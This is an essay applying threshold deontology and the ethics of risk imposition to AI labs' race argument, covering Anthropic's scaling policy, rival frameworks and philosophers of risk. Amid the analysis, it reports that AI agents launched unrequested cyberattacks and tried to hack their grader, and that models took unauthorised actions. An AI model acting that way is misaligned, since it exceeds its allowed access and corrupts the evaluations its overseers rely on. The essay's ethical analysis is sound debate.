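# Threshold deontology and the case for imposing AI risk to avert a greater one

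## The question and the concepts it needs

Threshold deontology is the view in moral philosophy that nobody may override a person's rights merely for a somewhat better outcome, but that someone may do so to prevent a large enough catastrophe. The dispute over advanced artificial intelligence raises this issue in practice. Several companies are building AI that some of their own senior staff think could kill everyone. Many of those who stay to build it offer the race argument, which is that a less careful company or a rival state would otherwise build it first. If people have a right not to face such a danger, anyone who relies on that argument has to explain why the right may be overridden.

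An exchange in September 2026 made the puzzle concrete. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) described Coxon's complaint in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

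Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Hubinger, who kept his job afterwards, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

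Two people looked at roughly the same danger and don't seem to differ much over the facts, yet one left and the other stayed. Coxon told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. In the week of the resignation, however, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Thompson (2026), in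 *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observed that the people who call for a slowdown mostly go back to work and build more powerful AI.

### How likely the builders and their critics think it is

Figures close to Hubinger's are common in the field. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", in a video that Reuters described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10% to 25%, but reports differ on what it measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which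 could be much less severe than extinction. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The broadest evidence comes from outside the companies. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of people who had published at leading AI venues. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that most were academics with no company affiliation. Disempowerment is a wider category than death, and the answers also depend on how the question is phrased. According to Smith, the median answer in the previous round varied between 5% and 10% for this reason.

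Other experts reject such figures. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs an AI company, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed Coxon's scenario outright but granted that AI carries many real risks (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, gives his own estimate of 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

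These numbers are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, but much better evidence of what its builders believe, which is what matters first in judging them. Marcus himself valued Coxon's post for showing how people inside the companies think. Some critics suspect that the warnings are marketing, but Alexander points out that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before either company existed. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

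If LeCun is right, both the race argument and the objection to racing lose much of their force, because neither a careful developer's system nor a careless rival's would threaten anyone with extinction. The main remaining argument for racing would be the fear of what a hostile state might do with AI that works as intended.

### The surgeon and the bystander

Philosophers test moral theories on simplified cases. One of the best known is Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses. Five of a surgeon's patients will soon die of organ failure. A sixth patient is healthy and has organs that would save all five, but the surgeon can get them only by killing that patient. Nobody will find out, and the killing will have no other effects, such as a loss of trust in hospitals.

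In a version with different numbers, a device will kill several million people unless one particular bystander's heart stops first. The bystander did not build the device and does not know it exists. An agent (in philosophy, whoever is acting) has a gun and a clear shot.

Most people say that the surgeon must not kill. They hesitate about the bystander, and many conclude, unhappily, that the agent may shoot. Yet the second case is designed to resemble the first. In both, the victim threatens nobody, and the victim's death is what saves the others. If the surgeon may not kill one to save five, it is not obvious why a larger number should make killing acceptable, or how large the number would have to be. Threshold deontologists try to explain the difference between the two reactions. A defender of racing who takes rights seriously also has to rely on that difference.

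Consequentialists judge both cases the same way, by the state of affairs each choice brings about. Utilitarians, the most familiar kind, look at the total of pleasure, happiness or welfare. By that measure five lives outweigh one, so the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient. The same reasoning applies to the bystander, where the margin is vastly bigger. Most people find the consequentialist answer in the surgeon's case monstrous. Some consequentialists respond by assessing general rules instead of single acts. A rule that forbids surgeons to kill their patients would presumably do more good than one that lets them decide case by case. Critics see such replies as an attempt to borrow the attractive parts of the opposing theory.

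That opposing theory is deontology, from the Greek word for duty. Deontologists hold that whether a choice is right does not depend on its results alone. They believe in constraints, which forbid treating people in certain ways even when doing so would have somewhat better results. A constraint against killing innocent people explains why the surgeon must refuse. Absolutists think that some constraints hold whatever the results, so they refuse in the bystander case as well, even if millions die. They have no gap between the two verdicts to explain either, but their verdict in the bystander case is hard to accept.

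A constraint also differs from a goal because it governs what each agent does and sets no target for the total number of violations. Suppose five other surgeons are each about to kill a patient for organs, and our surgeon could stop all five by killing one patient. Someone who wanted as few rights violations as possible, an outlook the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", would tell the surgeon to go ahead. On the familiar deontological view, the surgeon must still refuse. A developer who endangers people so that a worse developer will not endanger them more is reasoning like a surgeon who kills one patient to stop the other five surgeons.

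### Rights, and what can be done against them

<br>

Many deontologists explain constraints by appeal to rights. A right here is a claim on others that places a duty on them. If the healthy patient has a right not to be killed by the surgeon, the surgeon owes that patient in particular a duty not to kill. A surgeon who kills wrongs the patient, who has grounds for complaint even if the killing saves the other five.

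But the five will die if the surgeon refuses, and they too have an interest in living. The usual explanation of why refusing doesn't wrong them is that the surgeon would be allowing five deaths, whereas operating would be killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this difference between doing and allowing harm with two examples. Holding a baby's head under water until it drowns is killing, while seeing a baby face down in a puddle and leaving it there is failing to prevent a death. Both are terrible, and we may well have a duty to save the baby, but many deontologists hold that the duty not to do harm is stricter.

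The line between doing and allowing harm is not always clear. Some philosophers apply the more lenient standard for allowing harm to an agent who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, helps someone else to do harm, or hastens a death that was about to happen anyway. An example of the last is a rescuer who cuts the rope on a climber who is about to fall to his death and is dragging the rescuer down with him. AI developers make a roughly similar claim when they say that somebody else would build the same system regardless. Without some such claim, the distinction counts against them, because deaths from a developer's own system would be harm it had done, whereas deaths from a rival's system after the developer had stopped would be harm it had allowed.

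To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to do so without sufficient justification. Suppose you take a stranger's boat without asking because it is the only way to reach a drowning swimmer. You have infringed the owner's right to the boat, but hardly anyone would say that you violated it. The owner still has that right, so you ought to return the boat, explain yourself and pay for any damage.

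The same may be true of the agent who shoots the bystander. If saving millions justifies the shot, the agent infringes the bystander's right to life without violating it, though the bystander still suffers a terrible harm for other people's sake. Similarly, if a critic shows that AI developers act against people's rights, that establishes an infringement, which may still be justified. Developers, for their part, cannot rule out objections based on rights just by showing that racing would have good results.

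### What makes the AI case unusual

The surgeon's patient is certain to die, whereas a developer creates only a chance of harm, the *imposed risk*. The developer hopes that doing so will remove another chance of harm, the *averted risk*, which comes from what others would build. None of the estimates above measures either risk. Hubinger's figure covers AI from every source, so it does not show how much danger Anthropic adds or removes.

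Consequentialists weigh a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people counts as 800 million expected deaths. Deontologists have no equally simple method. Some hold that the strictest constraints apply to harm that an agent intends, as an end or as a means. AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, so on this view good enough consequences might justify risking a death. Others extend the constraints to harm that an agent foresees, at least when the agent is nearly certain of it, but a one-in-ten chance is far from certain. Still, it would be odd if a constraint against a surgeon killing one patient did not apply to a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

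The danger to be averted also comes from other agents. Unlike the device in the bystander case, which doesn't react to what the agent is thinking, a rival company can slow down, sign an agreement, or speed up because it sees others speeding up. How much risk a developer averts by racing therefore depends on its rivals' choices, which its racing may change. The developer may also misjudge its rivals. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

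The cases also differ in who gains. The healthy patient gets nothing from the operation, and the bystander would have lived if the agent had walked away. With AI, the people a developer endangers are largely the same people it claims to protect. If a careless rival's system might kill everyone, each person the careful developer endangers also stands to benefit from its success, provided that the averted risk really is larger. The possible harm is everyone's death in both cases, and only the chances differ. This makes the developer look less like a surgeon who cuts up one patient to save five and more like one who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who might well die without it, though a surgeon in that position would normally ask for the patient's consent first.

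## The argument for racing, as its defenders state it

The race argument has five premises, although its defenders rarely list them together.

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not this developer takes part.
2. This developer would create less danger than the one that would otherwise lead.
3. Taking part makes it likelier that the careful developer leads, or it raises the standards of the rest.
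4. The averted risk is much greater than the imposed risk, and no less harmful means would avert it.
5. When that is so, people's rights against imposed risk give way.

The conclusion is that this developer may build the dangerous system, even though doing so endangers people who never agreed to it.

Premises 1 to 4 are about facts and predictions, so evidence bears on them, at least in principle. Premise 5 is a moral claim, and no fact about China or OpenAI could establish it. An absolutist can accept the first four premises and still refuse to build. A utilitarian hardly needs premise 5, because utilitarians never thought that rights stood in the way. A utilitarian could also drop the word "much" from premise 4, since that word is there for people who take rights seriously.

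A hypothetical example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's 30%, and only the first system built matters. If the careful developer stays out, the rival wins and the danger is 30%. If it takes part, it has an even chance of winning, so the danger is half of 10% plus half of 30%, or 20%. By taking part, it imposes 5 percentage points of risk and averts 15. But if competition makes the rival hurry, and this raises the danger of the rival's system to 50%, the total is half of 10% plus half of 50%, which is 30% again, so the careful developer has made nobody safer and might now kill everyone itself.

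### Anthropic's reasons for building

Dario Amodei puts premise 1 strongly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describing humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". The speed of recent progress gives this claim some support. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that within four years, models went from hardly being able to produce one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

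The argument only requires a company to believe that enough others can and will build powerful AI, even if it isn't inevitable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rests his case on this weaker claim, that "a sizable number of actors" can build it. Timing is a bigger problem for premise 1. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. If a year matters that much, others would have to build the same thing at about the same time, not just eventually. Anyone relying on premise 1 therefore needs to estimate how much time the world would gain if a leading company withdrew.

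Premise 2 assumes that the danger depends on who builds the AI, so that it matters a good deal who leads. Amodei rejects the view, which he recalls some people holding, that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, whether someone can use a system to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong.

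It doesn't follow that Anthropic is the safer leader, but even some of its critics partly agree that it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed, yet lists among the arguments in its favour that Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's". Prosaic misalignment is, roughly, everyday misbehaviour that people can already observe. The comparison is useful, but it covers current models, while the race argument is mostly about much stronger ones. As the previous section described, Evan Hubinger admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning those.

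Amodei describes what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating their performance. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should behave as if this one had happened to it. He could easily have supported premise 2 by presenting the incident as proof that OpenAI is the careless rival, but his candid account makes the gap between the careful and the careless developer look smaller.

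Amodei defends premise 3 mainly by arguing that Anthropic can raise standards. He writes that staying out of AI development would deprive humanity of its benefits or just leave the technology to authoritarian states, and that rushing would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

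There is some evidence that it works. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits AI companies' safety frameworks with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Amodei's newest attempt is a promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic is doing this unilaterally and wants governments to require it of other frontier companies.

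Nicholas Decker, who writes an economics blog, defends the other half of premise 3, the value of leading. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety takes money and time, because a company has to monitor its models during training and delay whenever a situation looks risky. Only a company with some market power and a lead over its rivals can spare both. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would take bigger risks to stay in business. But Decker also believes there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least the next three years. He is therefore defending a much smaller imposed risk than the one Hubinger described, and people who share Hubinger's estimate can't adopt Decker's conclusion without further argument.

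Raising standards can also conflict with keeping a lead. A company that wants to raise its rivals' standards should be happy to see them catch up with safer systems, but to keep its lead it has to stay ahead of them, which gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. In the invented example above, that reaction wiped out the whole benefit of taking part.

Amodei has a further reason for building AI, which would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors and so is not part of the race argument. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Many people would override a right in order to prevent a catastrophe, but not merely to provide a benefit. The distinction is not sharp, though, since a death from a disease that AI could have cured is also a harm.

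### When the careless rival is China

The argument is different when the rival is a country. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as quoted by Bauschard in *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He says that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

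The first of these reasons applies premise 2 to a country instead of a company. Everyone could die whether America or China leads, and the claim is that this is less likely if America does. But the phrase "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, since the runaway agents that alarmed Amodei came from an American company.

The military reason for racing applies even if Chinese developers are careful. A perfectly aligned Chinese system would be dangerous because it would do what its owners wanted. But the developer would then be imposing a chance of everyone's death to avert a different harm, a chance of foreign domination, and premise 4 can't be assessed until someone says how much risk of extinction is worth accepting to avert a given risk of domination. A person who thinks extinction far worse than living under a hostile power might accept racing a careless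 company but reject racing a competent dictatorship.

Amodei's essay is mostly a call to slow down. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way. He also wants democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. But as Bauschard reports, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over the Chinese projects. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine months on safety. This version of the argument uses competition with China to limit how much democracies can slow down, which is much more moderate than saying the United States should go as fast as it can.

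Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Even with a better model, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers to produce drones. This objection considerably weakens the military reason for racing, but it does little to address the worry about careless alignment, since an uncontrollable system could be a disaster for everyone even if it gave its builders no military advantage.

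### Alexander's fallback plan

In *Against SURA*, published around the beginning of November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made a more strategic version of the race argument. He argued against a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think companies that take the alignment problem seriously must stop "regardless of whether they expect race dynamics to continue in their absence". They also think that employees who take the problem seriously should quit, whatever their role and however their company compares with others, and that a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own, even if it expects China to carry on.

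Alexander's preferred outcome is a global pause in AI development, which he calls Plan A. Everything else falls under Plan C. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows. Plan A is best and people should try for it, but it will probably fail, so in many of the futures where humanity survives, it has had to fall back on Plan C. Plan C works better if the leading companies are full of people who worry about alignment. Persuading those people to leave, or their companies to drop out, slightly improves the odds of Plan A at best and badly damages Plan C.

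Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and another opponent of the plan, sets out the stages of the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). For now, the companies that worry about alignment would race, widening their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they would agree among themselves to pause, unless only one such company is left in front. They would then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible and release it, in Alexander's words, "at the last possible moment" before the other companies would beat them.

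If the cautious companies have a six-month lead when they stop, they have up to six months for alignment work before the others catch up. The case for using that time late is that stronger models may teach researchers more. Amodei says something similar about the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment felt like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he now describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which is a reason to start using some of the lead now.

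The plan works only if the cautious companies are ahead at the critical moment, recognise it when it comes, and trust each other enough to stop together. Their lead must also be long enough to be useful. CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month, which is little time to solve a problem for which the company has no plan yet. In a reply to Buterin that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander grants that there is some risk of the companies failing to agree. He repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

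Alexander's version changes premise 4. A lesser-evil justification normally requires that nothing less harmful would work. Alexander names a less harmful option, the global pause, but argues that it probably won't happen. The premise therefore becomes that no less harmful means is likely enough to work for people to rely on it alone. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause will probably fail and that many good outcomes involve Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that reasonable campaigns for stopping do much damage to the fallback. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander overlooks a pause that ends if nobody else joins it.

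Alexander and Mowshowitz also disagree about premise 5. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks the case for stopping unilaterally relies on some combination of assumptions, one of which is that racing to superintelligence under present conditions is "deontologically evil". Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but he thinks racing does seem to be evil in that sense. If it is, the odds of Plan A and Plan C may not settle whether to race.

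### How the argument enters company rules

Leading AI companies publish voluntary safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the precautions they will take. Anthropic published its original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI, which researches AI governance, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

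Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company would respond more flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This is an odd image for a defender to choose, because Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast knowing that his judgement would fail once he heard the Sirens, and a company might likewise want to bind itself in advance against commercial pressure.

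The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on 2 December. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the responsible ones could no longer do their safety research. Premises 1 to 3 all appear in this argument. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

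The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not cause much more catastrophic harm with it than without it, and that the system is unlikely to cause such harm on its own. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, monitoring of its internal AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

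An appendix sets out when Anthropic will hold itself to a stricter standard. The commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress.

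| Situation | What Anthropic must believe | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, with clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are safe | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell |
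| A competitor has a better precaution | There is strong evidence that the precaution is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose that Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless rival is two months behind, which is the situation the race argument describes. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply, and the commitment to match safe competitors does not apply either, because one competitor is unsafe. Nothing in the appendix therefore obliges Anthropic to delay. Uncertainty has the same effect, because both commitments to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

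Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and on 30 November 2026 it showed some willingness to hold back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a six-week delay to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which Amodei said he could extend if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a release does not halt training, but it is a setback that a company intent only on winning would not choose.

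Anthropic also has a procedure for when it openly relies on the race argument. In its risk reports, it must assess the danger of its models in absolute terms and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. If such systems pose a high danger across the industry, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by what other developers are doing, it must also compare its models and precautions with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must approve the report. If the comparison plays a major role, the board must approve it too, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the board.

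This reasoning is called marginal risk analysis. Anthropic defines it as arguing that its own systems add relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks a rival poses, but the rival can avoid posing them, and it can make the same argument about Anthropic. Two companies could each truthfully report that they add little to the danger the other has created, even though the danger they create together is enormous.

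OpenAI worded its competitor clause differently in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities that OpenAI ranks as "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's conduct and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, which is a low bar if the rival has hardly any. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 named no specific triggering event. It stated only that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

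None of these clauses settles premise 5. Anthropic comes closest when it says that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". A utilitarian would agree. A person whom Anthropic endangers might reply that Anthropic has a duty to them not to do so, even if doing so lowers the total risk. This reply assumes that people have a right not to be put at risk, not only a right not to be harmed.

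## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

A developer could build a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone and, by luck, harm nobody. If the developer also infringed nobody's rights, the race argument would not need premise 5, because there would be no right to override.

Russian roulette is the usual test of whether a risk alone can infringe a right. Someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. It doesn't fire, and the man wakes up no worse off and never finds out. The philosopher Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that this has the typical features of an act that infringes someone's rights: no amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish the shooter afterwards.

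### Thomson's doubts

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, thinks we can explain why the shooter acts wrongly without supposing that he infringes a right. She calls such rights claims, and she interprets claims against harm broadly. In one of her examples, a man comes home and flips the light switch in his hallway, as he does every evening. Through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that the man has infringed his neighbour's claim even though he is not at fault, because what matters is what he in fact caused.

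Thomson is much less sure that people have a claim against being put at risk. People often prefer a certain bruise to a small chance of death, but she says this is a bad argument for counting the chance itself as a harm, since disliking a risk doesn't turn it into an injury. She also worries about how many people would have such a claim. Suppose a landowner carelessly throws a log onto the highway, and a neighbour who walks to work that way sees it in time. If every risk infringes a claim, the landowner has infringed the claims of everyone who could have tripped over the log, including a man who was in Hong Kong that day but might have changed his plans and flown home.

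Limiting the claim to high risks doesn't satisfy her either. She asks how high the risk must be, and points out that the log might have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose risk anyone could measure. She adopts neither version of the claim. On her account, Russian roulette is wrong simply because it imposes a high risk of death and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible.

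The objection about measurement is a good one in the case of the log, but it has little force when a developer expects a 10% chance of human extinction. The harm there is death, as in Russian roulette, where Thomson grants that the size of the risk is clearer.

### If every risk infringes a right

Thomson's man in Hong Kong is an instance of a wider difficulty that Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, call the "problem of paralysis". Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger the people under their flight paths. Smith's example is a man making toast, who runs a risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If each of these people infringes a right, it seems that people may do almost nothing. The obvious alternative is to allow a risk whenever its total benefits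 exceed its total costs, but this ignores who enjoys the benefits and who bears the risk, and rights were supposed to protect individuals from that kind of calculation.

David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right, but denies that almost all action is therefore wrong, which would follow only if rights were absolute. McCarthy thinks an ordinary driver is justified in infringing this right, just as a rescuer is justified in taking a stranger's boat, though far less is at stake on both sides in the driver's case.

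Like the consequentialists, he measures a risk by its expected harm, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain harm of one unit. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify the infringement. Very little is needed to justify a Sunday drive for pleasure, but speeding requires a much stronger reason, such as getting a badly injured passenger to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify the greatest risks, such as exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

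Smith finds it jarring that a right could be so weak that wanting toast instead of bread outweighs it. McCarthy suspects this reaction is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. He adds that people don't take small risks seriously enough when very large numbers of people are exposed to them, as is the case with some technologies.

A harder case for McCarthy compares two people who enjoy themselves equally. One goes for a drive that carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a man who lives by the road. The other plays Russian roulette on the same man, using a gun with a million chambers. The burden and the benefit are identical, but most of us would forbid only the roulette. McCarthy suggests the difference may be intention, since the driver foresees the risk but the shooter intends it.

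Smith's reply is convincing. Imagine that a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers to make him toast if he plays this very safe form of Russian roulette on his neighbour. He only wants toast and has no wish to endanger anyone. But if he accepts, he behaves hardly any better than a man who plays because he enjoys the danger. AI developers don't intend to kill anyone either, but if Smith is right, that does little to excuse them, and it matters less than what they are willing to risk and for what purpose.

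### If only high risks do

A right against only high risks would permit driving and making toast, but it would need a justified cutoff. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how slight a chance of violating someone's rights could be and still violate them. He considered using a fixed level of expected harm as the cutoff, but this conflicts with the natural-rights tradition in which he worked, which holds that stealing even a penny violates a right.

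Some invented figures show how much this would forbid. Suppose that dying is only as bad as losing a million dollars. Driving past someone with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing them then has an expected cost of ten cents, the same as stealing ten pennies from them. A cutoff low enough to forbid the theft would therefore also forbid the drive. Nozick found it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for his tradition to draw the line.

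Even a well-chosen cutoff would run into trouble when a small risk is imposed on many people. McCarthy describes a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. With a cutoff between these two risks, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right. But pouring it into the river would kill one person on average, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that it would kill somebody. McCarthy concludes that each of the million has a right and that their rights add up, though he admits that nobody has a complete theory of how they do.

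Dennis McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, had used a similar example to draw the opposite lesson, that a moral view based on rights cannot handle risk satisfactorily. Sune Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems both with cutoffs and with non-absolute rights that create duties to compensate. He thinks the problem of paralysis looks fatal unless someone can justify a cutoff.

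Nozick had suggested in a footnote that it might be a mistake to look for the line along the scale of probability at all. Smith instead asks whether the harm would be a normal result of the act, meaning one that would need no special explanation. Suppose the shooter picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of a death is one in 600,000, but if the sleeper died, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be in one of the revolvers. If a neighbour died because of somebody's toast, we would want an explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak, or a reason why nobody raised the alarm.

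On this view, people have a right against acts that could quite normally harm them, however low the probability. The view distinguishes the roulette case from the toast case, which neither of the other versions does. It also removes the river puzzle, because if harm to somebody in a group would be normal, then harm to at least one particular member would be too. Smith says much less about why people should have such a right. He offers one speculative reason, that an agent is not fully responsible for a harm that comes about only through an independent mishap.

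### What a risk takes away when nothing happens

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek objects to risks that never cause injury for a different reason. He argues that imposing a risk on someone narrows their safe options and so diminishes their autonomy. Suppose someone hides a trap on one of two paths through a wood. A walker who happens to take the other path gets home unhurt, but the person who set the trap left them only one safe way home, and had no right to make that decision for them.

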